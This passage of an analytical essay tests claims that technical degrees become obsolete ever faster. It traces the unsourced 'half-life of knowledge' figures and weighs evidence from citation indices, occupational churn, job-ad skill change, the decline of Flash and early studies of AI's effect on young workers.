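Other researchers have looked for a slowdown in invention itself. In 2005, the physicist Jonathan Huebner took a published chronology of science and technology, divided the number of important innovations by world population, and found that the rate peaked in 1873. Like Modis, who expects milestones to become less frequent, he thought technology was following a curve towards a limit.

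Huebner's count is weak evidence of a levelling off because it is divided by population. World population tripled between 1927 and 1999, so a constant number of innovations a year would appear as a two-thirds fall in the rate per person. That rate reflects how inventive the average person is, but the pace of social change depends on the total, since everybody can use what one person invents. The count also depends on a chronicler's judgement, as the milestone lists do, though its bias could run the other way and undercount recent inventions, whose importance often takes decades to become clear.

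A more systematic test uses citations. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. Their measure, the CD index, assumes that if a paper changes its field, later authors will cite it without citing the older work it built on, whereas if it only adds to that work, they will cite both.

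Suppose that in the five years after a paper appears, ten later papers cite it, its sources, or both. Four cite only the new paper and score +1 each, three cite both and score −1 each, and three cite only the sources and score 0. The index is the average, (4 − 3)/10 = 0.1. An index of 1 would mean that all ten cited only the new paper, and −1 that all ten cited both.

The measure is unreliable when a database lists no references for a paper. A single citation then gives the paper a perfect score of 1, because no later work can be recorded as citing its sources. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), by Holst and co-authors, argues that such entries produced the reported decline. Holst's team checked random samples of papers and patents with perfect scores and no recorded references. In the original documents, 93% of the papers and 98%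 of the patents cited earlier work, so nearly all of these perfect scores resulted from database errors.

Such errors can easily create a trend. If 10% of the papers from one decade and 1% of those from a later decade have false scores of 1, and all the others average zero, the average index falls from 0.10 to 0.01 without any change in the science.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original result with a regression that controls for works without recorded references. A decline remains, but for papers it is small, at least in the early decades. By 1969, their average disruptiveness index was only 0.013 below its starting level, on a scale from −1 to 1. A missing reference list raised a paper's score by 0.69, so a fall of less than two percentage points in the share of such papers would have lowered the average by as much. The dispute continues, but the reply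 makes the early decline look much smaller than it did in the original result.

A decline in the average would not settle premise 2 either way. The number of papers has grown so much that there could be as many disruptive ones as ever among many more minor ones. The productivity figures are better evidence of a slowdown because they measure what inventions contribute to the whole economy.

### Occupational churn

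Premise 3 is about working lives, and occupational churn is the most direct test of whether technology disrupts them faster than before. One simple way to calculate churn is to add up the sizes of the changes in each occupation's share of the workforce and divide by two. Suppose that over ten years farmers fall from 40% to 30% of the workforce, while factory workers and office workers each rise from 30% to 35%. The changes add up to 20 percentage points, so churn is 10% of the workforce.

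In *False Alarmism* (2017), Robert Atkinson and John Wu used US census data from 1850 to 2015 and found that occupational churn was at a historic low. Their employer and publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues for more technological innovation, so it had an interest in showing that workers had little to fear. But Deming, Ong and Summers reached much the same conclusion from their own analysis in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024). They found that the pace of change had slowed over time, and that the years from 1990 to 2017 were less disruptive than any earlier period back to 1880.

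The internet, email and the smartphone spread through American workplaces in these years, but the largest upheaval came much earlier, with the move out of farming. In 1880, 41% of American workers were in agriculture, according to Deming and colleagues, and the move continued until about 1960. If technology disrupted careers faster in each generation, the later period should have been among the most disruptive on record.

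Churn is an imperfect measure of whether training lasts. It misses changes within an occupation. A bookkeeper who moved from paper ledgers to spreadsheets had to learn a new way of working, but the census recorded the same job. Churn can also be high without anyone's training going to waste. A country can move a third of its workforce out of farming without a single farmer changing jobs, if the farmers' children take other work as their parents retire. The low churn of 1990–2017 is therefore strong evidence that occupations were not replacing one another ever faster, but weaker evidence about how fast skills changed within them.

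The period of slower change seems to have ended. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) describes the job market since the pandemic as changing very rapidly. The share of workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics has risen by more than half since 2010, mainly because of software and computing jobs. Retail sales employment has fallen by a quarter in a decade, probably because of online shopping. Marginal Revolution's *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024) summarises their earlier findings as showing more disruption in the latest four years than at any time since the 1970s, but adds that it is too early to separate an AI revolution from the effects of Covid.

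A return to the churn of the 1970s would be a clear break with the recent past but not a record. Deming and colleagues leave open whether the faster pace will last. The fall in retail jobs also shows how slowly a technology can affect employment, since people were already buying books online in the 1990s. The new figures would begin to support premise 2 only if churn rose above the levels of the early twentieth century and kept rising.

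## Where the claim about outdated degrees comes from

The claim that technical degrees become outdated almost immediately grew popular while the American job market was in its least disruptive decades since 1880. People who make the claim usually cite a half-life, the time after which half of what people learned in a field is supposedly out of date. The figures for engineers range from ten years down to about two. Nearly all of them are guesses, several copied from other people.

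Concern about outdated education came before the numbers. In October 1958, the anthropologist Margaret Mead lectured at the University of Illinois on obsolescence in American education. According to Past Daily, she argued that schools had developed on the assumption that what people learn in youth will serve them for life, which was true only in societies that changed more slowly.

The term "half-life" comes from physics, where it means the time it takes half of a radioactive sample to decay. That time is fixed because every atom has the same chance of decaying in any given year, however old it is. Librarians borrowed the term to describe how scientific literature ages, and a 1960 article by Burton and Kebler made this use well known. *Unfounded attribution of the “half‐life” index‐number of literature obsolescence* (Száva‐Kováts, 2002) documents earlier uses. The metaphor was also in print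 before the economist Fritz Machlup's *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States* (1962), to which popular accounts often trace the phrase "half-life of knowledge".

*The ‘Half‐Life’ of Periodical Literature* explains that the half-life of a literature usually means the period in which half of the currently active literature appeared. A short half-life doesn't show that old work has lost its value, because rapid growth in the literature can also produce one. If a field's literature doubles every 15 years and authors cite old and new papers equally often, half of all papers are less than 15 years old, so the half-life is 15 years. Line and Sandison (1974), in *Progress in Documentation*, complained that authors very rarely defined obsolescence and often assumed that the idea was valid. Most writers on engineering degrees adopted the term without counting citations.

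### The ten-year half-life

The alarm about engineers is usually traced to "Education for Oblivion", an article that Thomas Stelson of the Carnegie Institute of Technology published in April 1961. Kriegel (1964), in *The Role of Engineering Extension as a Service to Industry*, recalls that it shocked the scientific world. Stelson wanted graduates to spend 10% of their available time on new developments and another 10% refreshing training they weren't currently using. The second 10% addressed forgetting, which happens even in a field that doesn't change.

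In 1963, *Time* reported that "by one estimate" the knowledge of new engineering graduates had a half-life of about ten years, so half of what they knew would be obsolete by 1973. Thomas Jones (1966) wrote in an engineering journal article, *The Dollars and Sense of Continuing Education*, that "experts estimate" a half-life of not more than ten years. He didn't name the experts or describe how they had arrived at the figure. Jones was president of the University of South Carolina, and he was urging engineers to go to graduate school or at least to keep studying.

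Jones also used the half-life to calculate how much an engineer should study after graduating. By his reckoning, a degree takes 4,800 hours (120 weeks of 40 hours) and half of that is lost in ten years, so an engineer should study for 240 hours a year, or five hours a week with four weeks off. Even if the half-life is right, this is too little, because decay is fastest at the start and the new learning decays too. An engineer would need about 330 hours a year to stay at 4,800. With 240, the engineer's knowledge would fall towards the equivalent of about 3,500 hours.

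In a popular version of the claim, the half-life of an engineering degree fell from 35 years around 1930 to ten around 1960. Jones gives no figure for 1930 or any other earlier date. The 35-year figure may be little more than the length of a career. According to an essay on MIT News, before 1900 the techniques an engineer learned in school could last a whole career, which the essay takes to be 40 years.

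The 1971 newspaper article *Working world's obsolescence* gave a different figure for 1960. In it, the management scholar Elmer Burack put the half-life of a 1960 engineering graduate's knowledge at four to seven years. He added that this knowledge would be obsolete after eight to 14 years, but that is only two half-lives, after which a quarter should remain. The biologist Bentley Glass used similar numbers for a much more drastic claim in *Educational Obsolescence* (1970), an editorial in *Science*. He compared education in fast-moving fields to a car, due for complete replacement in five to seven years.

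### Attempts to measure it

The closest thing to a measurement in this history is a May 1969 article by Zelikoff on the courses that engineering schools dropped from their curricula. In a reader's letter about the article, Boynton (1969, *Letters to the Editor*) assumed that graduates lose about 10% a year in the early period after graduation. If that rate continued, the half-life would be 6.6 years.

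Counting courses is better than asking unnamed experts, because anyone can check a catalogue. But a school may drop a course that has nothing wrong with it, perhaps because it is short of teachers or wants to make room for something else. The result also depends on what one counts. Suppose that a school offers 40 courses, drops four and adds 12. Someone who took all 40 has had 10% of his courses dropped, but he lacks 25% of the new curriculum of 48. The count can also understate change, since a course called "Circuits" can keep its name while its contents change completely.

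Ferdinand (1966), in *On the Obsolescence of Scientists and Engineers*, tried to define the problem before measuring it. He called people obsolete if they use less effective methods than their field has available because they don't know the better ones. In his formula, the level of obsolescence is

100 × (1 − knowledge possessed / knowledge available)

An engineer's obsolescence on Ferdinand's scale rises whenever the field grows, even if he forgets nothing and everything he knows remains true. Kriegel quotes an estimate that scientific knowledge would double between 1960 and 1967. An engineer who knew his whole field in 1960 and learned nothing more would then have been 50% obsolete by 1967, so his "half-life" would equal the field's doubling time.

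Ferdinand therefore added a measure that counts only the knowledge a person's current job requires. He also reported a result that fits poorly with premise 3. After interviewing twenty technical staff and managers in ten laboratories, he concluded that specialists were probably least out of date in the fastest-moving industries, such as defence electronics, because they kept meeting new problems at work and so kept learning. Engineers in slow industries such as cars were most at risk, since a sudden change could catch them unprepared. Twenty interviews are weak evidence, and managers may not like to admit that their staff are behind. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means faster change in a field doesn't automatically make its practitioners more outdated.

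Philippe Kruchten (2008) informally reviewed old ideas in his own field, software, and estimated their half-life at five years. He calculated that of 200 things he had learned about software in school, only one or two would still be key ideas. He thought modularity, or building programs from separate parts, might be one of them. Kruchten actually compared the past with the present, but he relied on his own judgment of which ideas still mattered.

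### Smerdon's three numbers and their copies

The most widely copied figures come from *Lifelong Learning for Engineers*, which Ernest Smerdon wrote in 1996 after a workshop at the National Academy of Engineering. He reported that a decade earlier a group of experts had estimated the half-life of engineers' technical skills at 7.5 years in mechanical engineering, 5 in electrical and 2.5 in software. He named neither the group nor its method. The even steps of 2.5 years look more like a rule of thumb than a survey result. Smerdon pointed out that 2.5 years is less than the length of a degree, and that the numbers were "surely even smaller" by 1996.

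Later writers changed the numbers or what they meant. Stephens, in *Continuing Education for Technical Staff*, gives seven, five and two years. Kreiner (2006) writes in *Combating Obsolence* that engineers of every kind "lack currency" two and a half years after graduation unless they keep learning. Hoschette (2010), in *Lifelong Learning*, cites Smerdon's article for what "studies suggest" and widens the definition to knowledge that is "obsolete or forgotten". In a recent post, *Why Half Your Skills Expire Every Few Years*, Bhayani credits "later research" with a range of seven to two and a half years, which looks like Smerdon's. Many of these writers also had courses to promote. Stephens ran a training company, Kriegel was writing about university extension courses, and Smerdon belonged to a committee on career-long education. They may still be right, but they had little reason to question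 a short half-life.

Another statistic shows how uncritically people repeat such figures. In 1964 Kriegel wrote that the world's scientific papers would fill seven sets of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* every day, or 60 million pages a year. In 2006 Kreiner repeated the figure of seven sets a day, but said they would contain more than two million papers. By Kriegel's page count, seven sets come to about 164,000 pages, so each page would have to hold about a dozen papers. The unchanged figure also implies that daily output did not grow in 42 years, which is inconsistent with an explosion of knowledge.

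The claim reached a mass audience through a slide show that Karl Fisch, who worked at a Colorado high school, made for a faculty meeting in August 2006. By June 2007 at least five million people had seen it online, according to Ride the Wave Foundation's *Did You Know?* (2014). Widely shared versions state that new technical information doubles every two years, and that therefore half of what students learn in the first year of a four-year technical degree will be outdated by the third. The inference fails for the same reason as Ferdinand's formula: a field can grow without making what students already know outdated. A 2012 update was made for use at Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded.

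James Plummer, Stanford's dean of engineering from 1999 to 2014, had more authority. He put the half-life of engineering information at "probably three to five years" in Stanford Magazine's *Breaking with Tradition* (2010), and concluded that Stanford should teach students how to keep learning. A stronger remark comes second-hand from McGee's *Taking the half-life of knowledge seriously*, which quotes Plummer as saying that he used to tell students to go out and have a good time, because whatever Stanford taught them would be obsolete when they graduated. This sounds like a joke, and in a 2008 talk, reported in Electronic Design's *Undergraduate Engineers Can Expect New Curricula* (2009), Plummer still wanted engineers to learn mathematics and physics.

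Other engineers have repeated similar figures without a source. Craig Barrett, a former chief executive of Intel, put an engineer's half-life at "only a few years", according to The Week's *The half-life of software engineers*. An engineer writing for EMBS, a society for biomedical engineering, reported having "heard various estimates" of five, ten or a few more years.

By 2017 the claim had widened to skills in general. The World Economic Forum opinion article *Skill, re-skill and re-skill again* claims that a student's skills are usually out of date by the end of a four-year course. It also mentions a half-life of about five years, the time in which a skill loses half its value. It gives no source for either statement, and the two are inconsistent.

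### How much is left at graduation

The disagreement is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that students learn at a constant rate for four years and that everything they learn has the same half-life, *h*. Of what they learned *t* years before graduation, the share 2^(−*t*/*h*) is still current on graduation day. Averaging this over the four years gives

share still current = *h*(1 − 2^(−4/*h*)) / (4 ln 2)

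where ln 2 is about 0.693. The table applies the formula to the half-lives above.

| Half-life | Where it comes from | Still current at graduation |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | popular claim for about 1930 | 96% |
| 10 years | unnamed experts, in Jones | 87% |
| 7.5 years | mechanical engineers, in Smerdon | 84% |
| 5 years | electrical engineers, in Smerdon; any skill, in the World Economic Forum article | 77% |
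| 3 years | Plummer's lower figure | 65% |
| 2.5 years | software engineers, in Smerdon | 60% |
| 2 years | implied by Fisch's slides | 54% |

With any of these half-lives, more than half of the degree is still current at graduation, even though several are shorter than the degree. This is because students learn half of the material in the last two years, so it has had little time to age. For half of the degree to be outdated by then, the half-life would have to be about 1.7 years, and none of these sources gives a figure that low.

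Hoschette makes the case look stronger by using the second year of the course as his example. He writes that, with a half-life of 2.5 years, 50% of what a software student learns that year is obsolete by graduation. That is correct, but 66% of what the student learns in the third year and 87% of what they learn in the fourth would still be current.

The formula assumes that teachers always teach the latest material. If what they teach is already five years old on average, the result falls from 77% to about 38% with a five-year half-life. Most of a degree could therefore be outdated at graduation even in a field that changes at a moderate pace. But the main cause would be an outdated curriculum, which a school can update without shortening the course or waiting for technical change to slow down.

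### Running the trend forward

If the half-life really fell from 35 years to ten between 1930 and 1960, it was halving about every 17 years. At that pace it would have reached 1.7 years around 2002, and half of a four-year degree would have been outdated at graduation. By 2026 the half-life would be about eight months, and less than a quarter of a degree would be current at graduation. For an engineer who graduated in 2020 and learned nothing afterwards, less than 1% of the degree would still be current.

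Nobody seems to have proposed anything so extreme. The next table compares the trend with the estimates that people actually gave.

| Date of estimate | Estimate | What the trend implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | about 10 years (Time) | 8.8 years |
| About 1986 | 2.5 to 7.5 years (Smerdon) | 3.4 years |
| 2008 | 5 years (Kruchten) | 1.3 years |
| 2010 | 3 to 5 years (Plummer) | 1.2 years |
| 2017 | about 5 years (World Economic Forum) | 0.9 years |

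Estimates of the half-life have stayed around five years since the 1980s, and Burack's estimate for the class of 1960 was similar, at four to seven years. They are mostly guesses, so they can't prove that the real half-life was constant. But premise 3 requires it to keep falling, and the estimates from the people most worried about obsolescence haven't fallen. Engineering students also still begin with centuries-old calculus and mechanics, which would make no sense if a degree lost half its content every eight months.

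### Four meanings of "outdated"

The numbers are hard to compare partly because "outdated" has at least four meanings, and knowledge can fit one without fitting the others. Knowledge can be false, because somebody has found a mistake or the facts have changed, as when a building code is revised. It can be true but superseded by a better method, like knowledge of a retired programming language. It can be unused because the graduate's job doesn't call for it, as is often the case with calculus. Or it can be something employers no longer pay extra for.

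| | Calculus | Retired programming language | Old building code |
|---|---|---|---|
| False? | No | No, the manual still describes the language correctly | Yes, if taken as a statement of current law |
| Superseded? | Partly, since software does many of the calculations | Yes | Yes |
| Unused? | By many graduates | By nearly all programmers | Not entirely, since older buildings followed it |
| Unpaid? | Not in jobs that depend on it | Usually, though firms with old systems may pay well for it | Mostly, though skill in applying codes keeps its value |

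Only the building code becomes false, and it is probably the easiest of the three to update. An engineer who knows the old edition can read the changes in the new one, because the physics of beams and loads is the same. So the share of a person's knowledge that is out of date is a poor guide to how much retraining they need.

Thomas Frey's *The Half-Life of a College Education* (2013) conflates several of these meanings. Frey writes that the three least useful courses he took in college were slide rules, Fortran programming on punch cards, and calculus, which he has never used. Calculators replaced slide rules, and newer equipment replaced punch cards, but nothing replaced calculus. Frey went into work that didn't need it, which he could also have done a century earlier.

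The published half-lives also mix these meanings. Ferdinand's definition refers to superseded methods, and Kruchten's five-year figure roughly does too. The World Economic Forum's five-year figure refers to lost value, which one can test against wages. Hoschette's refers to what is "forgotten", a fifth meaning unrelated to technical change.

Using a single half-life also means assuming that calculus and a programming language become outdated at the same rate. Suppose that half of a degree consists of principles with a half-life of 40 years and the other half of tools with a half-life of two. After ten years, 44% of the degree is still current, which looks like a half-life of a little under ten years. But nearly all of the tools are obsolete by then, so the total falls only to 35% over the next ten years. Extrapolating the early losses over a whole career would greatly exaggerate how much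 of the degree will become obsolete.

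## How fast technical skills lose value

Job advertisements list the skills employers want, so comparing old and new ones measures obsolescence better than guessing a half-life. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, the economists Deming and Noray (2020) compared about 22.7 million American online advertisements from 2007 and 2019. The advertisements listed nine skills on average, ranging from communication to JavaScript.

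For each occupation, they calculated the share of advertisements that mentioned each skill in each year, and added up the differences, ignoring whether a share rose or fell:

skill change = Σ |share in 2019 − share in 2007|

Suppose that in one occupation, mentions of Flash fall from 40% of advertisements to none, mentions of JavaScript rise from 50% to 60%, mentions of Python rise from none to 30%, and nothing else changes. The score is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8.

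The average score was 3.0. Computer occupations scored highest, at 4.8, followed by managers in advertising, marketing and sales, at 4.0. Engineers scored 3.8, schoolteachers 1.6 and drivers 1.3. The method may understate change in licensed professions such as medicine, because hospitals don't need to ask for a new skill that every medical school already teaches.

A skill that replaces another counts twice in the score, once for the loss and once for the gain. With nine skills in each advertisement, a score of 3.0 means that employers replaced about one and a half of the nine in twelve years. At that rate, replacing half of them would take about 45 years. For computer occupations, the same calculation gives 27 years. These figures are rough. Computer advertisements may list more than nine skills, which would make the true figure for those occupations longer, and a skill can keep its name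 while its content changes, which would make it shorter. But even half of 27 years is far longer than the two to five years that people usually claim for software.

Deming and Noray also counted obsolete skills, meaning those that had nearly or completely disappeared by 2019. About 16% of computing and mathematical job advertisements in 2007 listed at least one, such as Flash or the page-layout program QuarkXPress. New skills were more common, appearing in 47% of the 2019 advertisements in these fields.

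Experienced workers had to learn the new skills too. In computing and engineering, about 41% of advertisements asked for a new skill, whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with twelve years' experience. In other occupations the share fell from 29% for beginners to 24% for people with at least four years' experience. Employers evidently expect older engineers to be able to retrain.

### Why a shrinking advantage is not a worthless degree

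If employers keep changing their requirements, engineers should gain less from experience than people in slower fields. Deming and Noray express this with a simple model. Let *w* be the general level of pay in a career, *H* what a graduate learned in school, *a* what a worker learns each year, and *Δ* the share of the work that is new each year. Earnings in year *t* are then

*w* × [*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*] × (1 − *Δ*)^(*t* − 1)

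The middle term rises as the worker learns, and the last term falls as old tasks disappear. A career with a high *w* and a high *Δ* starts well, but earnings grow slowly.

American graduates' earnings between 2009 and 2017 fit this description. People with degrees in engineering or computer science earned about 45% more than graduates outside business and the sciences early in their careers, and 33% more by age 50. The advantage of business graduates fell from 38% to 20%, while the relative earnings of graduates in the natural and social sciences rose with age. In a 2018 draft of the study, the advantage of technical degrees fell by more than half in the first decade of work, a figure people still quote. In the published version, the comparable drop is for people with other degrees who work in engineering or computing. Their advantage starts near 40% and falls to 20% within ten years.

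Engineering graduates' pay advantage can shrink as a percentage and still grow in dollars. Suppose that other graduates earn $50,000 at 24 and $100,000 at 50. With the advantages just given, engineering graduates' pay nearly doubles, from $72,500 to $133,000, and the gap widens from $22,500 to $33,000. Deming and Noray conclude that most other graduates never quite catch up.

The shrinking advantage also seems to come from the job, not the degree. Engineering and computing graduates who work in other fields gain on their colleagues as they age, whereas we would expect them to lose ground if their education were losing its value. This doesn't prove that the degree caused the gain, because these graduates may be more able than average or may have moved into better jobs. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the degree is obsolete at graduation.

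The model also gives a rough estimate of how much faster technical skills lose value. If two careers differ only in *w* and *Δ*, the ratio between their earnings shrinks each year by the factor (1 − *Δ*₁)/(1 − *Δ*₂). If the earnings advantage falls from 40% to 20% in ten years, technical skills lose about 1.5% a year more than other graduates' skills. If technical skills had a five-year half-life, they would lose 13% of their value a year, and other graduates' skills would have to lose nearly 12% a year to fit the same fall in the advantage. That seems far too fast for a group that includes history teachers. The real difference may be larger than 1.5%, since people whose skills aged badly may have left technical jobs and dropped out of the comparison.

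The narrowing may have causes other than obsolescence. Natural science graduates gain ground partly because so many go on to graduate school, and some professions keep their best-paid posts for older people. The data also compare people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grow older. A 50-year-old engineer in 2015 graduated in about 1987 and may never have had a 45% advantage. Older surveys show similar patterns, which makes this less of a worry.

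Deming and Noray's evidence on career moves can also be read in more than one way. At age 26, 59% of engineering and computing graduates worked in those fields, but by 50 only 41% did. Nearly all of the decline came from moves into management outside technical fields. Some of these people were probably escaping the need to retrain, but many successful careers also lead to management. Deming and Noray find that people with high scores on an aptitude test leave technical jobs soonest, which they explain by arguing that fast learners gain most where their learning accumulates. But firms would also be likely to promote high scorers.

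### Workers after the death of Flash

Flash is a more direct test because its decline had a clear starting date. It was a set of tools for making animations, games and advertisements for the web, and it took months or years to learn. On 29 April 2010, Steve Jobs announced that Apple's phones and tablets would not support it. *The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2020) tracks Flash specialists on a large online market for freelance work.

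Job openings that required Flash fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015. That is a half-life of a little over two years, as short as any of the popular figures for engineering degrees. Yet hourly pay for Flash work didn't fall. The number of applicants per opening stayed about the same, because specialists left for other work and newcomers learned something else.

Average pay could hide losses if only the best specialists stayed, so Horton and Tambe also compared individual Flash workers with similar freelancers who had other technical skills. They still found no fall in average pay. Flash workers were no more likely to leave the market, but they began applying for different kinds of jobs while Flash openings were still fairly plentiful. Experience from one project helps a freelancer win the next, and Flash experience became less useful for this after Apple's announcement. Horton and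 Tambe explain in the published version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* that this gave developers a reason to switch before any fall in pay.

The average concealed a difference by age, as older workers lost pay and hours while younger ones had modest pay rises. This fits MacDonald and Weisbach's theory in *The economics of has-beens*, in which older workers find it uneconomic to update their skills. If retraining costs $20,000 and raises pay by $3,000 a year, it brings in $105,000 for someone with 35 years left to work but only $15,000 for someone with five. The same technical change can therefore make one person's training obsolete but be a minor expense for another. In the 2025 version of their study, Horton and Tambe suggest that employers with old systems could benefit from hiring older workers, who care less about a skill's future.

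Flash was in some respects an easy case, because programmers could move into a large and growing market for other web skills, though their Flash experience didn't fully carry over. A steelworker in a town with one mill would have fewer choices. Still, the case shows that a technical skill can disappear within a few years without making the people who learned it poorer on average. It also shows that wages are an unreliable measure of obsolescence, since hourly pay alone would not have revealed the collapse of Flash.

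### Differences between fields and courses

In *Obsolescence of knowledge and career publication profiles*, McDowell (1982) used the age of citations in academic work to measure how fast knowledge ages in different fields and how career interruptions set scholars back. Deming and Noray report that he found citations decayed faster in physics and chemistry than in history and English. A physicist who takes five years off to raise children therefore probably has more to catch up on than a historian who does the same. Part of the difference in decay may come from how fast each literature was growing.

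Earnings can also show how fast schooling goes out of date, but this effect is hard to separate from ageing, because a 55-year-old engineer is both older than a new graduate and further from university. Neuman and Weiss (1995), in *On the effects of schooling vintage on experience-earnings profiles*, separated the two by adding obsolescence of schooling to a standard model of earnings. If schooling goes out of date, people with more of it lose more, so their pay should peak after fewer years of work. Using the 1983 Israeli census, they found that extra education made pay peak earlier, and that this effect was larger in high-tech industries than in low-tech ones. This supports the idea that technical schooling goes out of date faster, but one census can't show whether it did so faster in 1983 than in 1963. Rosen (1975), in *Measuring the Obsolescence of Knowledge*, had earlier made preliminary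 estimates for white American men, also using earnings from a single year, 1959.

Most estimates for software, including Kruchten's five years, are informal. In *Software Engineering Principles* (1999), the software writer Steve McConnell thought a half-life of three years was about right for knowledge of particular technologies, but he distinguished this from knowledge of software engineering principles. Deming and Noray's data partly support the distinction, since changes in named software packages account for about a third of the turnover in skills.

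These studies measure what happens after graduation. Whether courses are already out of date when students take them is a separate matter, and Biasi and Ma (2022), in *The Education-Innovation Gap*, studied it with the text of 1.7 million syllabuses and 20 million academic articles. They represented each document by the technical terms it contains, giving less weight to terms that were already common when it was written. They then calculated how closely each syllabus resembled articles of different ages:

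gap = 100 × similarity to articles 13–15 years old / similarity to articles 1–3 years old

A syllabus that is equally similar to older and recent research has a gap of 100, and one closer to recent research has a lower gap. In 2020, a course on Visual Basic, an old programming language, would have had a larger gap than one on Julia, a newer language. Mentioning calculus raises a syllabus's gap only slightly, because the term appears in so many documents that it gets little weight.

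The average gap was 95.3, so a typical syllabus was slightly closer to research from the previous three years than to research from more than a decade earlier. Basic undergraduate courses averaged 95.7 and graduate courses 94.7. The distance from 100 is hard to interpret because the vocabulary of academic articles may also have changed. The sample covers only about 5% of American courses and overrepresents very selective universities. Even so, one wouldn't expect this result if universities generally taught material that was years out of date.

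An instructor would have to replace about 61% of a syllabus's content to move it from the most outdated quarter of syllabi to the most current quarter. Differences between instructors accounted for 25% of the variation in how current courses were, differences between fields for 4%, and differences between schools for only about 2%. Biasi and Ma also found that instructors who were active in research taught more recent material, especially when their research was close to the subject of the course.

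The gap between a typical course and current research stayed stable over the years and fell when a new instructor took over. This suggests that universities do revise their courses, since the gap would grow every year if the syllabus never changed. A university can therefore do much to keep its courses current by changing who teaches them.

### Whether obsolescence has sped up

Premise 3 requires a comparison over time. Showing that programming skills age faster than teaching skills doesn't establish it, because that could have been equally true in every generation. A direct test would measure the same field in the same way for several generations of graduates, and few studies come close to doing this.

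| Study | What it compares | Can it show a speed-up? |
|---|---|---|
| Deming and Noray, online advertisements | Occupations, between 2007 and 2019 | No, it covers one interval |
| Deming and Noray, newspaper advertisements | Five-year periods from 1973 to 1998 | Yes, within those years |
| McDowell | Academic fields | No |
| Neuman and Weiss | Industries in one census | No |
| Kruchten | One person's judgement of one field | No |
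| Horton and Tambe | One skill before and after 2010 | No |
| Biasi and Ma | Courses and the research of their time | No, instructors revise courses as research changes |

The best evidence comes from the newspaper advertisements that Enghin Atalay and colleagues collected from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Boston Globe. Deming and Noray used them to calculate skill change over successive five-year periods. In occupations outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), the pace stayed roughly constant. In STEM occupations, it more than doubled between 1973–1978 and 1978–1983, rose again in 1983–1988 and fell in the 1990s. An engineer who graduated in 1978 therefore faced faster change in the first decade of work than one who graduated in 1988. This contradicts premise 3 for at least one pair of generations, in the field where people most often assert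 it.

Whether change was faster in 2007–2019 than in the 1980s remains unknown. The newspaper and online data list skills differently, so Deming and Noray scaled the data to give both periods the same average, which would remove any long-run rise or fall. The newspapers also covered only a few cities, and their advertisements stop before the smartphone.

Pay provides a partial check, because one American survey covers the whole period from the 1970s. If new techniques make older workers' training obsolete, young STEM workers' pay should rise relative to that of older ones when skills change quickly. Young workers had almost no such advantage in 1974–1978. It rose to 18% and then 24% in the 1980s, fell to 16% around 1990 and to 8% in 1994–1998, and was very high again in 1999–2003. Some of that last rise may reflect firms competing for young programmers during the technology boom rather than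 obsolescence. The advantage rises and falls with waves of new technology, and its peaks do not show that each generation's training becomes obsolete faster than the last.

Employers' forecasts don't show a steady speed-up either. According to the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, employers expect 39% of workers' core skills to change or become outdated by 2030. The corresponding figure was 44% in 2023 and 57% in 2020. Judging by the job advertisements Deming and Noray studied, employers replaced about a sixth of the skills they asked for over twelve years, so 39% in five years would be much faster. But the two sources define skills differently, and the Forum's figure is a prediction. Employers also stand to gain if governments and workers pay for more training, and the Forum runs a campaign for retraining. Its surveys are useful evidence of what managers expect, but much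 weaker evidence of how fast skills lose value.

### AI and the first job

Generative AI could reduce the value of a degree by taking over the work itself, in which case learning a newer version of the same skill wouldn't help. When Flash declined, people still did the work with other tools, so a specialist could recover by learning them. By contrast, a firm that uses AI for routine code may not need another junior programmer, even one who writes it in the latest language. The skill keeps some value because somebody has to check what the machine produces, but fewer people may be able to earn a living from it.

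The two processes should affect age groups differently. New techniques usually favour recent graduates, as they did in the 1980s, because recent graduates have learned them and many older workers haven't. A machine that does simple tasks threatens recent graduates first, because firms usually give those tasks to beginners.

The best-known evidence looks more like the second pattern. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In August 2025 they reported a 13% relative fall in employment in the most exposed occupations. In their August 2026 update, employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

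The 19% gap measures employment relative to the comparison group, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. If employment in exposed occupations falls from 100 to 95 while employment in the comparison group rises from 100 to 117, the gap is 19%, although exposed occupations have lost only 5% of their jobs. Even those may be jobs that firms left unfilled after someone moved on. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", which is another reason not to read the figure as a measure of layoffs.

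In the first version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggested that AI can replace codified knowledge from formal education more easily than practical knowledge from experience. If they are right, this is the closest the evidence on skills comes to premise 4. A graduate's knowledge could lose much of its market value by graduation, even if all of it were still correct and current, because a machine supplies it cheaply. This remains a hypothesis, because the payroll records show who has a job but not which kind of knowledge employers have stopped paying for.

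In a September 2026 analysis, Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a computing graduate who takes a sales job is employed outside the exposed occupation, and one who starts a master's degree isn't looking for work. The lack of a spike makes it unlikely that AI has already shut large numbers of graduates out of work altogether, but it is weaker evidence about whether they found the jobs they trained for.

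Remote work could also explain the gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home, and beginners may be harder to train remotely. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at a large firm got more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates, and that junior engineers benefited most. A remote firm might therefore prefer experienced staff even without AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reported in 2025 that remote-friendly occupations alone didn't account for their result, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Technology firms also faced higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom at about the time ChatGPT appeared. If AI is the main cause, the gap should keep growing as firms use more AI, including in occupations that had no hiring boom.

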